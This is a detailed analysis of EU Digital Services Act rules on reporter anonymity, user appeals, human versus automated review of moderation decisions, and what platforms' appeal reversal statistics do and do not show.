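The moderator who judges the post doesn't need the reporter's name. On a small local service, the moderator might know both the reporter and the person who wrote the post. Staff who investigate false reports or contact the reporter do need the name, and the platform can limit access to those staff. The model that sorts the case should not receive it.

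### What the law allows

The main rule on disclosure is Article 17(3)(b) of the DSA. When a platform restricts a post or account, its statement of reasons must include the facts it relied on and, "where strictly necessary, the identity of the notifier" (quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*). The notifier is someone who has reported illegal content, so the clause does not seem to give platforms a reason to name people who report breaches of the platform's own rules.

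Recital 54, an explanatory passage in the text from the Council of the European Union, limits disclosure of the identity of the person who reports to cases where it is necessary to establish that the content is illegal, such as infringement of intellectual property rights.

Copyright is the usual exception to anonymity because whether a use is legal can depend on who is complaining. Suppose a photographer claims that the player used her picture without permission. The player may have a licence from her, or the club may own the picture, but he cannot make either defence without knowing who claims the rights. By contrast, whether "You are finished on Saturday" is a threat does not depend on which of the twelve people reported it.

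Husovec applies the same test to other kinds of content. Someone accused of defamation needs to know whose reputation is at stake, but that person may not have sent the notice. For child abuse images, the reporter's identity is often irrelevant. In a copyright case, an agency may complain on a photographer's behalf. The user then needs to know who owns the picture, but not which employee filled in the form.

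The DSA is less clear about whether a platform can require the reporter's name. Recital 50 states that the reporting system should "allow, but not require" identification, while recital 53 states that it should ask for the reporter's identity to prevent misuse, except for reports of child sexual abuse offences. The two are compatible if the system may ask for a name but must accept a report without one.

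In draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025), which represents the EU's data protection authorities, interprets the law as allowing platforms to require a name only if they cannot otherwise determine whether the content is illegal. Under this interpretation, the name requirements that HateAid found are generally unlawful, although the platforms appear to consider them compliant. HateAid wants the DSA to explicitly permit anonymous reports.

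The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2025) are not definitive. Public consultation on them ended on 31 October 2025, and the board leaves interpreting the DSA itself to the authorities responsible for it and the courts.

Even a careful platform cannot guarantee that a reporter's name will stay secret. Husovec points out that if the platform refuses to disclose the name, the reported user may still be able to obtain it under national law. When a platform alerts the authorities to a suspected threat to someone's life or safety, it must also give them information that identifies the relevant user. Husovec notes that this term could cover the victim as well as the suspect. If the frightened team-mate is both the victim and the reporter, the police may learn his name without his agreement.

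### The accused person's need to know

The strongest objection to secrecy is that people cannot defend themselves against an accusation if they don't know who made it. A reporter may be a rival, a former partner or someone who owes the accused money. Secrecy also makes false reports safer to send, and the accused is often the only one who could explain the reporter's motive.

A platform can tell the accused person the substance of the accusation without revealing who made it. This works well when the evidence is the post itself. If a player posts "You are finished on Saturday" and a rival reports it, the rival's motives do not change the words, and the player can explain them without knowing who complained.

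Keeping the reporter anonymous works less well when the evidence is the reporter's word. Suppose the only sign of a real threat is a team-mate's claim that a player threatened him in the car on Thursday. The player cannot answer the claim without hearing it, and once he hears it he will know who made it. The reporter's honesty also matters much more than it does in a report about a post, because a moderator can read the post but can't check what was said in a car.

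The moderator can do some of the testing on the player's behalf by asking the reporter for messages or other evidence. The player could also say who might hold a grudge against him, and the moderator could take this into account without confirming whether any of those people had reported him.

### Records of reliability

A platform can look for false reporters without showing their names to reviewers. Under each code, it can record how many reports the person has sent and how many the platform upheld. A simple estimate of reliability is

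reliability = (upheld reports + 1) / (decided reports + 2).

A new reporter starts with a reliability of 50%. One upheld report out of one raises it to 67%, and 45 out of 50 raise it to 88%, so a single lucky report counts for less than a long record. If a code's reliability is very low, a specialist can look up the account behind it and investigate.

Such a record measures how often the platform agreed with the reporter, and the platform may be wrong. In HateAid's test, lawyers checked every item before reporting it. YouTube removed 32% of the items, while X removed about 67% after a simple report. If each removal counted as an upheld report and everything else as a rejected one, the same careful organisation would look much less reliable on YouTube than on X. The items were not a representative sample, and their content differed between platforms, but a gap this large is a reason not to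 treat the score as a measure of honesty.

The record should also leave out reports that the platform never answered, because the lack of an answer does not show that a report was false. In 2024, YouTube communicated no decision on 48% of HateAid's reports.

A low score should at most move a report down the queue. Someone who has sent ten silly complaints about referees can still receive a real threat, and the target of a first threat may have no record. The player should not see the code, because he could use it to link several complaints to the same person.

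### Who may authorise disclosure

In the few cases where a user needs the reporter's identity, a named employee should have to approve the disclosure and record the reason. The employee can check whether the user could make the same defence with less information, such as only the name of the company that owns a picture. There are too many copyright notices for an employee to approve each disclosure, so a platform could make it a standard rule to disclose the rights holder's name and state this on the notice form.

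The EDPB's draft supports parts of this procedure. Under it, a platform should define in advance when disclosure is necessary, pass on only the data that the user strictly needs, and tell reporters that disclosure can happen. A sentence on the form might satisfy the last point. The EDPB's short factsheet, *GDPR and DSA* (2025), goes a little further and advises platforms to inform the reporter before a necessary disclosure. A specific warning is much more useful to the team-mate than a general sentence he read weeks earlier, because it gives him time to object or to make sure he is safe.

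If he objects, the platform has to consider what it can still prove without him. His account of the car journey could justify moving the case to the front of the queue, making the player's account read-only for a few days or, if the danger seems real, calling the police. It should not justify a permanent ban if the player never gets to hear and answer the accusation.

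## Who should decide an appeal

If the platform has already banned the player, an appeal is his chance to answer the accusation. Suppose the platform removed his post "You are finished on Saturday" as a threat and closed his account. He appeals, explains that the post announced that his team-mate had lost his place in the side for Saturday, and attaches the team sheet.

A real appeal provides four things that rerunning the same model on the same post does not, even if the platform calls the result a review.

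| | Second run of the same system | Appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | The photograph and the caption | Also the player's explanation and the team sheet |
| Decider | The model that saw a threat | A person or model that has not judged the post before |
| Power | May change a label | Can restore the post and the account and cancel the strike |
| Reasons | Names the rule again | States why the team sheet did or did not change the result |

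New facts matter most when the first decision rested on a misreading. FutureFive's *Businesses exhaust options over suspended Meta accounts* (2026) describes Stan McDowall, a New Zealand wedding photographer whom Meta suspended in May under a rule against exploiting people for profit. The notice listed sex trafficking and forced labour as examples. McDowall thinks Meta suspended him because of a post earlier that day looking for a paid babysitter. If he is right, one sentence from him could have settled the case. He paid for a subscription that offered contact with a human agent, but Meta blocked him after he had raised his query five times.

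Users can supply the right facts only if they know what they are accused of. Jane Ross-Davie, a nutrition coach in the same report, lost her accounts in February. Nine months later she learned that a post showing her toddler running around at the beach had triggered the suspension. Until then, any explanation she sent Meta could have left out that post.

A new reviewer, however independent, also needs to see the original content to judge an appeal. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that hears disputes between users and platforms in the EU, received more than 4,600 cases about account bans on Meta's services in the year to March 2026. According to MyJoyOnline's *Meta repeatedly snubs EU body over Facebook and Instagram user bans*, Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of them.

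Husovec (2024) explains in *Principles of the Digital Services Act* that an appeal under the DSA can correct any part of the first decision, including a failure to act or a penalty that was too heavy. A reviewer could therefore find that the Saturday post broke a rule but replace the ban with a warning. Husovec also infers that platforms have to keep disputed content for the six months in which users can appeal, since they can't restore what they have deleted. The right to appeal does not cover warning labels or decisions to disclose information about a user, so a reporter whose name the platform revealed could not complain this way.

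Both sides may appeal. If the platform removes the post but leaves the account open, the player can ask for the post back while the team-mate who reported it asks for a ban. One reviewer should handle both appeals, because separate reviewers may each hear only one side. This is hard to arrange because each side has six months to appeal, and the second appeal may arrive long after the platform has decided the first.

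### A thousand wrongful bans

Suppose a platform wrongly bans 1,000 people and all of them appeal. If a reviewer who errs independently of the first system is wrong 10% of the time, 100 of the bans stand. If the first system decides the appeals and repeats its error 80% of the time, 800 stand.

The system may still be the more accurate of the two. If it made those 1,000 mistakes while checking a million innocent accounts, it was right about 99.9% of them, and the reviewer is right only 90% of the time. But the 999,000 people whom the system judged correctly have nothing to appeal against. The innocent users who do appeal are exactly the ones it got wrong, so

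wrongful bans that stand = wrongful bans appealed × P(second decision wrong | first decision wrong).

A platform that defends automated appeals by citing its model's overall accuracy is quoting the wrong number.

An appeal can be independent of the first decision without a person deciding it. A second model trained on different data may make different mistakes, while a person who sees the first model's label before opening the post may repeat its error. New facts also help, because a model that reads the player's explanation is working from different input. To measure how independent its appeals are, a platform can return bans it has since found to be wrong to the appeal queue, unmarked, and count how many its reviewers or models uphold.

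An independent reviewer will also make some mistakes that the original system would not. Suppose another 9,000 people appeal, all of them correctly banned. The reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time reinstates 900 of them. If the original system reverses only 1% of its correct bans, it reinstates 90. An independent reviewer can reinstate innocent users, but must also be accurate, or many violators will return.

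### Two readings of Article 20(6)

Article 20(6) of the DSA, reproduced in Prighter's *Internal complaint-handling system*, requires platforms to decide complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff and "not solely" by automated means.

On one reading, a person has to take part in every appeal. The sentence is about "the decisions", meaning the reasoned replies that platforms send to individual users. If a model refuses the player's appeal and nobody at the company opens it, that particular decision seems to have been solely automated.

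On the other reading, people have to supervise the system that decides. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman defend this view in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024). They point out that "supervision" can mean a higher-level role than examining each complaint. Recital 58, which explains the article, calls for human review where platforms use automated means. Grammatically, this review applies to the complaint-handling systems, not the complaints.

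Griffin and Stallman's other arguments concern the purpose of human review. They start from six purposes listed by three legal scholars: correcting errors, justifying decisions, protecting dignity, assigning responsibility, giving users someone to talk to, and preserving jobs. They reject the last because moderation jobs are so bad. They also doubt that a badly paid worker on another continent protects anyone's dignity by glancing at a post, and they think the DSA already makes platforms responsible. That leaves correction, justification and communication with users.

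To correct errors, they would have a smaller, better-paid team of experts study representative samples of decisions in depth. The experts would need to know what triggered each flag, and their findings would go back into the model. If a reviewer found that the model had mistaken a team selection for a threat, she would describe what distinguishes the two, which could help other players who never appealed. If she only restored the post, the model would make the same mistake again.

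Sampling doesn't help a player whose case isn't sampled. Griffin and Stallman accept this for minor decisions but not for bans. They argue that someone who completely loses access to a platform should generally be able to appeal to a human representative and communicate with them properly, with narrow exceptions such as spam and duplicate accounts. For permanent bans, the policy they propose is therefore close to the first reading, although they don't think the text requires it.

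Husovec's position is less clear, because he writes that humans must oversee decisions on appeals, which fits either reading. He also argues that the duty to give a reasoned decision requires the platform, at a minimum, to respond properly to the user's objections. A reply that ignored the team sheet and said only that the post "violates our policy on violence" would fail this test, whether a person or an AI wrote it. He agrees to a limited extent that procedures should be stricter for account terminations than for minor measures such as labels.

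The first reading fits the words "not solely" better, and a recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. The second makes better sense of "supervision", which would be an odd word for a duty to decide each case in person. EU legislators also wrote a more direct rule in the Copyright Directive, which makes decisions to block or remove uploads subject to human review. To be safe under both readings, a platform would have a qualified person take part in each refusal and have experts audit samples.

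The GDPR may also entitle a banned player to human intervention. Article 22 does so if the platform relies on its contract with him to justify an automatic ban. But if the DSA itself counts as the law that authorises the ban, the GDPR requires only suitable safeguards, and the appeal under Article 20 of the DSA may be one of them. His right to human intervention would then depend on Article 20(6).

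### Commitments and complaints

Meta says publicly that its expert teams make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, which is more than the looser reading would require.

In a September Canadian Press report, *Toronto woman says Meta won’t let her talk to a human*, Karadeglija (2026) writes that Jasmine Ault lost Facebook and Instagram accounts with 20 years of memories and could reach only AI chatbots. TechRadar's *‘It feels almost sick to me’*, which relies on an interview with the broadcaster CBC, adds that Meta closed her appeal within minutes, ruled out another, and never told her which rule she had broken.

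If Ault's account is accurate, either a person spent a few minutes at most deciding her appeal, or software refused it and nobody could overrule the software, which would mean Meta broke its commitment. Neither report shows which happened, and Meta had not replied when the Canadian Press story appeared.

Meta accused Sarah Jane Solomon, a 16-year-old in Maryland, of child sexual exploitation and banned the Instagram account where she posted about training dogs. The family says Meta refused her appeal within 24 hours. CBS News' *Meta finds Baltimore County teen did not violate sexual exploitation policy* reports that Meta restored the account and apologized within a couple of hours of the station's inquiry. The station also asked whether people take part in bans or appeals, but got no answer. Another Maryland family received a notice that they could not request another review and that Meta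 would permanently delete all their information, according to CBS News' *Some Maryland Instagram, Facebook users say Meta A.I. wrongly flags accounts*. If Meta deletes that information, a reviewer who later finds the ban was wrong cannot restore it.

YouTube makes a broader claim than Meta, saying that people evaluate every appeal under its community guidelines, as Search Engine Journal reports. Creators challenged this in November 2025. On 8 November, YouTube's support account told a creator who had been waiting since 1 October that appeals can take time because staff review them manually. Others replied with screenshots of appeals that YouTube had refused two to five minutes after submission, according to PPC Land. *YouTube denies AI was involved with odd removals of tech tutorials* describes an appeal that failed within one minute, and in that case too YouTube insisted that the decisions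 were not automated.

PiunikaWeb (2025) reports that YouTube later said it had manually re-checked hundreds of the cases circulating online and upheld most of the terminations. This is some evidence that most of those bans were right, although YouTube was checking its own work. It doesn't show whether a person or a program refused the original appeals, because a program can also refuse an appeal correctly.

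The owner of Chase Car, a YouTube channel with news about electric vehicles, says an automated system cut off its income and a human reviewer then cleared it. Months later YouTube terminated the channel for spam. Search Engine Journal reports that, according to the owner, a certified EU dispute body found that the termination "was not rightful", but YouTube had not acted on the ruling. If this is accurate, the reviewer's finding in the channel's favour did not protect it for long. A platform could attach such findings to the account and require a person to look at them before banning the user on similar grounds.

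A regulator has now intervened on the narrower issue of account recovery. CityNews' *Facebook owner signs undertaking with Canada privacy czar for easier account recovery* (2026) reports that Meta signed a compliance letter after the federal privacy commissioner received 60 complaints about lost accounts. Meta promised "reasonable efforts" to help users whose accounts had been hacked or suspended for breaking its terms. It has also made appeals easier and will ask for less information. The commissioner can reopen the investigation if Meta doesn't keep its commitments. According to the December report, people had complained that they could not reach anyone at Meta or get a clear answer. The report mentions no finding on whether people or software had decided their appeals.

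The complaints from Canada and the United States also can't be evidence of a breach of Article 20(6), because it protects users in the EU. They are relevant to whether the companies keep their own promises.

### What a fast reply proves

A very fast refusal is good evidence that the review was shallow. If an appeal is refused after two minutes, nobody can have spent longer than that on the case. That is too short to watch a channel's back catalogue, or to ask the creator a question and wait for the answer. In the Saturday case, two minutes might be enough to open the team sheet, but hardly enough to check with the club that it was genuine.

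A quick refusal is weak evidence that no person was involved. A reviewer with a short queue can open an appeal at once and refuse it in a minute. The appeal may also be a repeat, which software answers because a person has already decided the first one. YouTube limits how often a creator can appeal one termination, according to its *Channel or account terminations* help page.

How much weaker depends on a figure that outsiders don't have. Suppose 90% of automated refusals and 10% of human refusals arrive within five minutes. If the platform automates half of its refusals, 90% of the fast ones come from software. If it automates only 5%, software accounts for just 32% of the fast ones:

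(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

Screenshots on social media do not help to find the true share, because people have more reason to post a reply that shocked them than a careful refusal they waited nine days for.

A slow reply doesn't show that a person decided the appeal, because an appeal can wait in a queue for five weeks before software refuses it in a second.

The platform's own logs could settle the question if they showed who opened the appeal and for how long, which material that person saw, and whether that person had the authority to reverse the decision. Users could see part of this record. McConnell writes that people should keep access to information about their violations and pending appeals even after a ban, and the Oversight Board has proposed a dashboard that would also show what role AI played in moderating a user's posts, according to MediaPost's *Meta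 Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. Adding a line saying whether a person decided the appeal would take the platform very little work.

### Could people decide them all?

The usual objection to having people decide appeals is that there are too many. Griffin and Stallman note in Verfassungsblog that YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments in three months. They quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek's view that even the fraction of decisions that users appeal would overload any workforce of practical size.

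The arithmetic is less forbidding than that suggests. Suppose users of the large platforms file 165 million appeals in two years and a reviewer spends two minutes on each:

- 165 million × 2 minutes = 330 million minutes, or 5.5 million hours
- 5.5 million hours ÷ 2 years ÷ 1,600 working hours a year ≈ 1,700 full-time reviewers

A total of 1,700 people is manageable when divided among several of the richest companies in the world. Griffin and Stallman put Facebook's moderators alone at 15,000.

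But the calculation leaves out a good deal:

- **Hard cases.** Two minutes is about as long as the refusals that angered YouTube's creators. At 20 minutes per appeal, the platforms would need about 17,000 people.
- **Languages and peaks.** Appeals don't arrive evenly. Meta listed a single reviewer for Maltese, who presumably sleeps and takes holidays, and a faulty update can produce a month's appeals in a day.
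- **Other work.** Reviewers need training, breaks and someone to check their decisions. Someone also has to write the reasons and read what the user sends back.
- **More appeals.** If appeals start to work, more people will file them. On YouTube, every additional 1% of those removed videos and comments that users appealed would require almost 1,000 more reviewers at two minutes each.

Grouping appeals about the same content reduces reviewers' work. If 500 people appeal against the removal of the same picture, a reviewer needs to study it only once, though she still has to read each person's appeal.

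The objection about volume is strongest against giving every appeal the same treatment. Suppose 5% of the 165 million appeals concern accounts and the rest concern single posts or comments. Spending 20 minutes on each account appeal and two minutes on each of the others would take about 2,500 reviewers. If people decided only the account appeals, as Griffin and Stallman roughly propose, about 860 would be enough. The 5% is invented, but volume is a poor reason to let software alone refuse an appeal against a permanent ban.

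Griffin and Stallman warn that heavier workloads lead moderators to approve whatever the software decided. Hiring more people would not necessarily resolve this concern about quality, because a company could satisfy a headcount rule with 1,700 people who approve the software's decisions in the same way.

### Letting AI grant appeals but not refuse them

A middle position would let software reverse a restriction by itself but send every other appeal to a person. The player gets his account back at once if the model accepts his explanation. Otherwise a person decides, so no innocent user stays banned because of a software decision alone.

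The main reason to let an automated system decide an appeal is speed. The No Kings organisers got their account back after an automated re-review, and they are unlikely to have been better off waiting for a person.

Suppose users file 10,000 appeals, 3,000 against wrongful restrictions and 7,000 against correct ones. The AI grants 60% of the first group and, by mistake, 2% of the second. Human reviewers decide the rest and are wrong 10% of the time.

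| | People decide every appeal | AI may grant, people decide the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful restrictions that stand | 300 | 120 |
| Violating posts or accounts that return | 700 | 826 |
| Appeals that people have to review | 10,000 | 8,060 |

The rule saves less work than one might expect, because a person must still review every appeal the AI would reject. An appeal succeeds if either the AI or the human reviewer accepts it, so fewer innocent users stay restricted, but more violators return.

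Whether the rule prevents more harm than it adds depends on the sanction. Under the invented figures used earlier, wrongly hiding a post does 1 unit of harm, wrongly banning a user does 50, and failing to act against a violation does 5. If all 10,000 appeals concern posts, the rule prevents 180 units of harm and adds 630. If they all concern bans, it prevents 9,000 units and adds the same 630, so it is well worth adopting even without counting the reviews it saves.

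However, some people face much greater risk than the averages suggest. If just 17 of the 126 additional violators were like the violent stalker, at 500 units each, the rule would do more harm than good even for bans. The threatened journalist in the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* had already waited for Meta to review the threats, and an automated reversal could expose her again after Meta had recognised the danger.

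Violators will also learn which explanations the model accepts. "It was about the team selection" is easy to write, and an LLM can produce a convincing team sheet. If a false explanation has a 2% chance of success and the user may try 20 times with independent results, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 33%. A platform that lets AI grant appeals has to limit the number of attempts, and should let the model rely only on facts it can check, such as a fixture list on the club's website.

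The grant-only rule would also break Article 20(6) if that article requires a person in every appeal, because an automatic grant is still a decision on a complaint. A grant can also go against the person who reported the post. If the team-mate's report got the post removed, restoring it rejects his report, and he may then appeal.

The rule works best for cases without an identifiable victim, such as an account mistaken for a bot or a babysitting advert mistaken for trafficking. Threats, stalking and sexual exploitation should go to a person whatever the model's assessment, and so should any case reported by the post's target. For the Saturday post, if the AI finds the team sheet on the club's website while the player waits, it can attach the link and move his appeal up the queue. A person can then decide before the match, and the team-mate can hear that the post is coming back before he sees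 it.

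## What appeal outcomes show

If the player wins his appeal over "You are finished on Saturday", the platform records one reversal. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have appealed 165 million decisions directly to the platforms since the DSA began to apply. The platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million.

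Most people who lose a post never appeal, so the 30% reversal rate for appeals can't be taken as the error rate for all moderation decisions. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' decisions enforced their own rules, so in most reversals a company probably changed its mind about its own policy rather than about the law.

### Reversals by platform

*DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* covers the second half of 2025, when very large platforms reversed their decisions, in whole or in part, in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The row below for Facebook and Instagram combines their separate rates, which are between 30% and 40%.

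| Service | Complaints | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Facebook and Instagram | 15.3 million | about 36% |
| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Google Shopping | 2.3 million | 90.3% |
| SHEIN | 0.5 million | 93.5% |
| Amazon | 0.4 million | 67.1% |
| Snapchat | 0.1 million | 11.8% |
| Google Search | 17.8 million | not disclosed |

Shops and social networks moderate different things. A reversal at SHEIN, a fashion retailer, probably restores a product listing. Without SHEIN, Amazon and Google Shopping, the overall rate would be about 35%. The 45.3 million also excludes Google Search, which received more complaints than any other service but did not publish the outcomes of those complaints. Most platforms published newer reports in August 2026, so these rates are no longer the latest.

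YouTube's 9.6% looks odd next to its earlier figures. Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025) shows that YouTube reversed 247,357 decisions after complaints and upheld 193,764 in the first half of that year, a reversal rate of 56%. The rate was 36% for advertisements on YouTube and 40% for the two combined.

YouTube's reversals fell by about a fifth, from about 867,000 in the first half of the year, including decisions on advertisements, to about 673,000 in the second, while complaints more than tripled. The common EU reporting format began with the second period, so YouTube may have started to count more things as complaints. The drop in the reversal rate from 40% to 9.6% is therefore weak evidence that YouTube became less willing to admit mistakes.

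The 56% also does not measure how often YouTube restored a deleted video or a terminated channel. Google notes that most of the reversals concerned limits on creators' earnings, and it calls such reversals an expected outcome.

### Suspensions for unfounded appeals

Article 23 of the DSA also lets platforms stop processing complaints from users who keep sending manifestly unfounded ones. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 1,654,304 such suspensions in the second half of 2025, of which YouTube made 1,516,915, or 92%.

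Six months earlier, Google had reported that YouTube did not restrict any users' ability to complain, but it listed 114,362 suspended appeals about advertisements on YouTube. The new figure may therefore count appeals rather than people, which would make it less surprising. If it counts people, YouTube suspended one user for every 4.6 complaints it received.

These suspensions can raise or lower the reversal rate, depending on how YouTube counts the complaints it closes. Google says it closes a suspended user's requests without assessing them. If YouTube counts those complaints as decisions it upheld, they lower the rate. Suppose each of the 1.5 million suspensions led YouTube to close two complaints unread. YouTube would then have reviewed about 4.0 million of the 7.0 million complaints, and the reversal rate among those would be about 17%, compared with 9.6% for all complaints. If YouTube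 instead leaves closed complaints out of its totals, suspensions raise the rate by removing weak appeals.

Suspending a user's right to appeal can hide some errors, however YouTube counts the suspensions. Suppose the player has appealed against the removal of ten obvious insults and been barred from appealing for six months. If the platform then wrongly removes the Saturday post, he cannot appeal, and the mistake never appears in the figures.

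### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The share of appeals that succeed depends on both how often the platform is wrong and who appeals. Suppose a platform removes a million posts, 20,000 of them (2%) by mistake, and its reviewers never grant an undeserved appeal.

| Wronged users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Deserved appeals granted | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1% | All | 38% |
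| 30% | 5% | All | 11% |
| 5% | 1% | All | 9% |
| 30% | 1% | Half | 19% |

The platform makes the same 20,000 mistakes in every row. In general,

overturn rate = *e*·*a*·*g* / (*e*·*a* + (1 − *e*)·*c*),

where *e* is the share of removals that are wrong, *a* is the share of wronged users who appeal, *c* is the share of other users who appeal, and *g* is the share of deserved appeals that the platform grants. An outsider who knows only the overturn rate cannot work out *e*. TikTok and YouTube could have the same error rate despite reversing 46.2% and 9.6% of complaints.

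The table also shows two ways a platform can improve its published figure without improving moderation. It can move from the first row to the third by making its appeal form hard to find, or from the first row to the last by refusing half of the valid appeals. In the last row, 3,000 people with valid appeals do not get their posts back.

Google Shopping shows how far the two rates can differ. In the first half of 2025, sellers and other users in the EU appealed against fewer than 0.07% of its automated moderation actions. Google reversed 71% of the appealed actions it had finished reviewing, but these made up less than 0.05% of all its automated actions. Google and its critics could each quote the figure that suits them. Actions that nobody appealed are excluded from the 71% and counted as correct in the 0.05%.

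Even a single platform's approval rate can depend on whether duplicate appeals are counted. Automattic approved 3,255 user appeals, rejected 2,960 and classed 1,441 as duplicates. It reports an approval rate of 43%, but the rate is 52% if duplicates are excluded.

Some reversals do not correct a mistake by the first reviewer. Google says it may reverse a decision because the user supplied more information. If the player attaches the team sheet and gets his post back, the first reviewer may still have applied the policy correctly to what she could see. A platform may also restore a borderline post out of goodwill, to avoid a long argument with the user.

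The player may not be able to attach anything. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* describes the Commission's view that Meta's appeals make it hard for EU users to explain why they disagree with a decision or to provide evidence. Meta denies breaking the law. If the Commission is right, fewer of Meta's reversals rest on new facts, and some users with a good explanation lose appeals they should win.

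Internal appeals also provide very little information about harmful posts that a platform leaves up. Of the 489,532 complaints about YouTube content in the first half of 2025, 98.8% came from people objecting to an action against their own content or account. Only 5,782 came from people whose request to remove something had failed.

### Machines and people in the same total

The published data do not show whether software or people made the original decisions that platforms later reversed, so nobody outside the platforms can divide the 39.1% into separate rates for software and people. The common EU format has one section for complaints and their outcomes, and platforms describe their automated tools separately, according to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*.

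Some companies publish how often they overturn automated decisions. Google overturned 0.17% of its fully automated decisions on advertisements from the EU after a person reviewed them. Appeals by EU developers reversed fewer than 1% of automated actions on Google Play, its app store. Meta publishes the automation overturn rate described earlier. None of these figures comes with an equivalent figure for decisions by human moderators.

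A matching figure would still need careful interpretation. If a platform lets software remove obvious spam and sends posts like the one about Saturday to people, its human decisions may be overturned more often on appeal because the cases are harder. A fair comparison would require assigning similar cases to software or people at random and checking every decision, including those nobody appealed.

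The totals also mix minor and serious sanctions, since an appeal over a deleted comment counts as much as one over a permanent ban. The Google category closest to bans combines complaints about terminated accounts with some complaints about advertisements, and Google reversed 7% of the decisions in it in the first half of 2025. Most of those terminations may have been correct, since spammers can appeal too. Google may also be reluctant to reverse terminations, and the figure doesn't show which explanation is right.

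### What successful appeals can prove

Appeals are more useful for establishing a minimum number of mistakes. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) develops this idea into a test of a platform's accuracy target. All three authors work at Meta. The paper is theoretical and reports no results for Meta or any other company.

If a platform grants an appeal because the removal broke its own policy, that removal was wrong by the platform's own standard. The number of these reversals is therefore a minimum for the number of wrongful removals, regardless of who appeals or why. If most wronged users don't appeal, the true number is higher.

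Some reversals are not genuine admissions of a mistake, so the test allows for a share ε of undeserved ones:

wrongful removals ≥ (1 − ε) × reversals.

A platform has missed its target if

(1 − ε) × reversals / removals > permitted error rate.

In the paper's example, a platform removes a million items and later reverses 47,000 of the removals after appeals. It had promised an error rate of at most 3%, or 30,000 mistakes, but it has conceded 4.7%. The platform could object that some of its reversals were too generous. That objection succeeds only if more than 36.2% of them were undeserved:

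1 − 30,000 / 47,000 ≈ 36.2%.

The test can also give a warning before the six months for appeals are over, because the count of reversals only grows. If appeals arrive steadily and would eventually produce 47,000 reversals, the count passes 30,000 when about 64% of the appeals have come in. If they would eventually produce 150,000, it passes 30,000 at 20%.

The conclusion holds only under these assumptions:

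- **Same removals.** Every reversal belongs to one of the million removals, and the platform counts each removal at most once. A reversal in July of a removal from the previous December does not belong in a count for July's removals.
- **Same question.** The second reviewer used the same evidence, policy and standard as the first. A player who wins because he sent a team sheet does not count.
- **Competent review.** Apart from the allowed share ε, a granted appeal identifies a removal that really did go against the policy.
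- **A fixed target.** The platform set the target for this particular group of removals before it knew the outcomes.

TikTok's public figures show how much depends on these conditions. Its reported precision of 97.6% implies an error rate of 2.4%. In the second half of 2025, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints. That is 2.8% of the 258.69 million decisions that TikTok made on its own initiative, a total Trujillo and colleagues found in its report. TikTok therefore seems to have conceded more mistakes than a 2.4% error rate would produce.

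But this comparison does not meet several of the conditions. The 97.6% covers only automated decisions and is a measured result, not a target. Some of the 7.1 million reversals may concern decisions made by people or in an earlier period, and others may rest on new facts. The contradiction disappears if just 13% of the reversals do not belong in the count. Agarwal and colleagues say such a mismatch between two sets of records is the most likely reason for a platform to fail the test and should be checked first.

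They apply the same reasoning to violations that a platform misses. Suppose a platform removes a million items, and it also leaves up 140,000 items that it later removes after users report them. If it judged those items by the same policy and evidence both times, it missed at least 140,000 violations. Even if every one of the million removals was correct, its recall was at most

1,000,000 / 1,140,000 ≈ 87.7%.

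This limit is valid only if the million includes every correct removal of that kind of content, whichever team or system made it.

Passing the test does not show that a platform moderates well. The platform may have few reversals because users don't appeal, or because it rejects their appeals. According to the paper, granting fewer appeals stops the test from flagging a problem without correcting any wrongful removals. If the classifier, the reviewers and the auditors all misread "finished" as a threat, the platform will also reverse few of those removals, however many there are.

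The test is hard to apply at present because the DSA makes platforms publish accuracy figures after the event but doesn't make them commit to a level of accuracy in advance. It also doesn't define accuracy. A platform could report the share of its decisions that survived appeal, and could then improve that figure by refusing more appeals. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish a target for each kind of content before the reporting period begins, and that they also publish the number of reversals. They accept that platforms might set targets so low that they could never miss them.

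### Out-of-court decisions on the merits and by default

Users can ask an independent body to review a decision that the platform has refused to change, but few do. In the second half of 2025, users submitted 14,989 disputes to such bodies, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided.

The Commission says that in the first half of 2025 these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. For the second half, *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* counts 7,770 decisions on all very large platforms, 85.5% of them against the platform. The two figures cover different platforms, so the increase does not prove that moderation got worse. Much of the increase may also come from cases in which nobody judged the content.

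Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) lists default decisions separately in its annual figures. After accepting a dispute, the Centre asks the platform for the content. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the Centre may make a default decision in the user's favour, without judging whether the post broke the rules.

| Decisions, April 2025 to March 2026 | Number | In the user's favour |
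|---|---|---|
| After review of the content | 2,907 | 59% |
| By default | 7,378 | 100% |
| All decisions | 10,285 | 88% |

The 88% is close to the 85.5% for all dispute bodies, which suggests that the overall figure also includes many defaults. The timing also fits, because the Centre began accepting disputes about suspended accounts in June 2025, and most of its default decisions concern such accounts.

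Appeals Centre Europe's earlier figures have the same problem. Its *Transparency Report* (2025) says that more than three-quarters of its first roughly 1,500 decisions overturned the platform's decision. Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of those reversals came by default, and that users won only about half of the cases in which the platform supplied the content.

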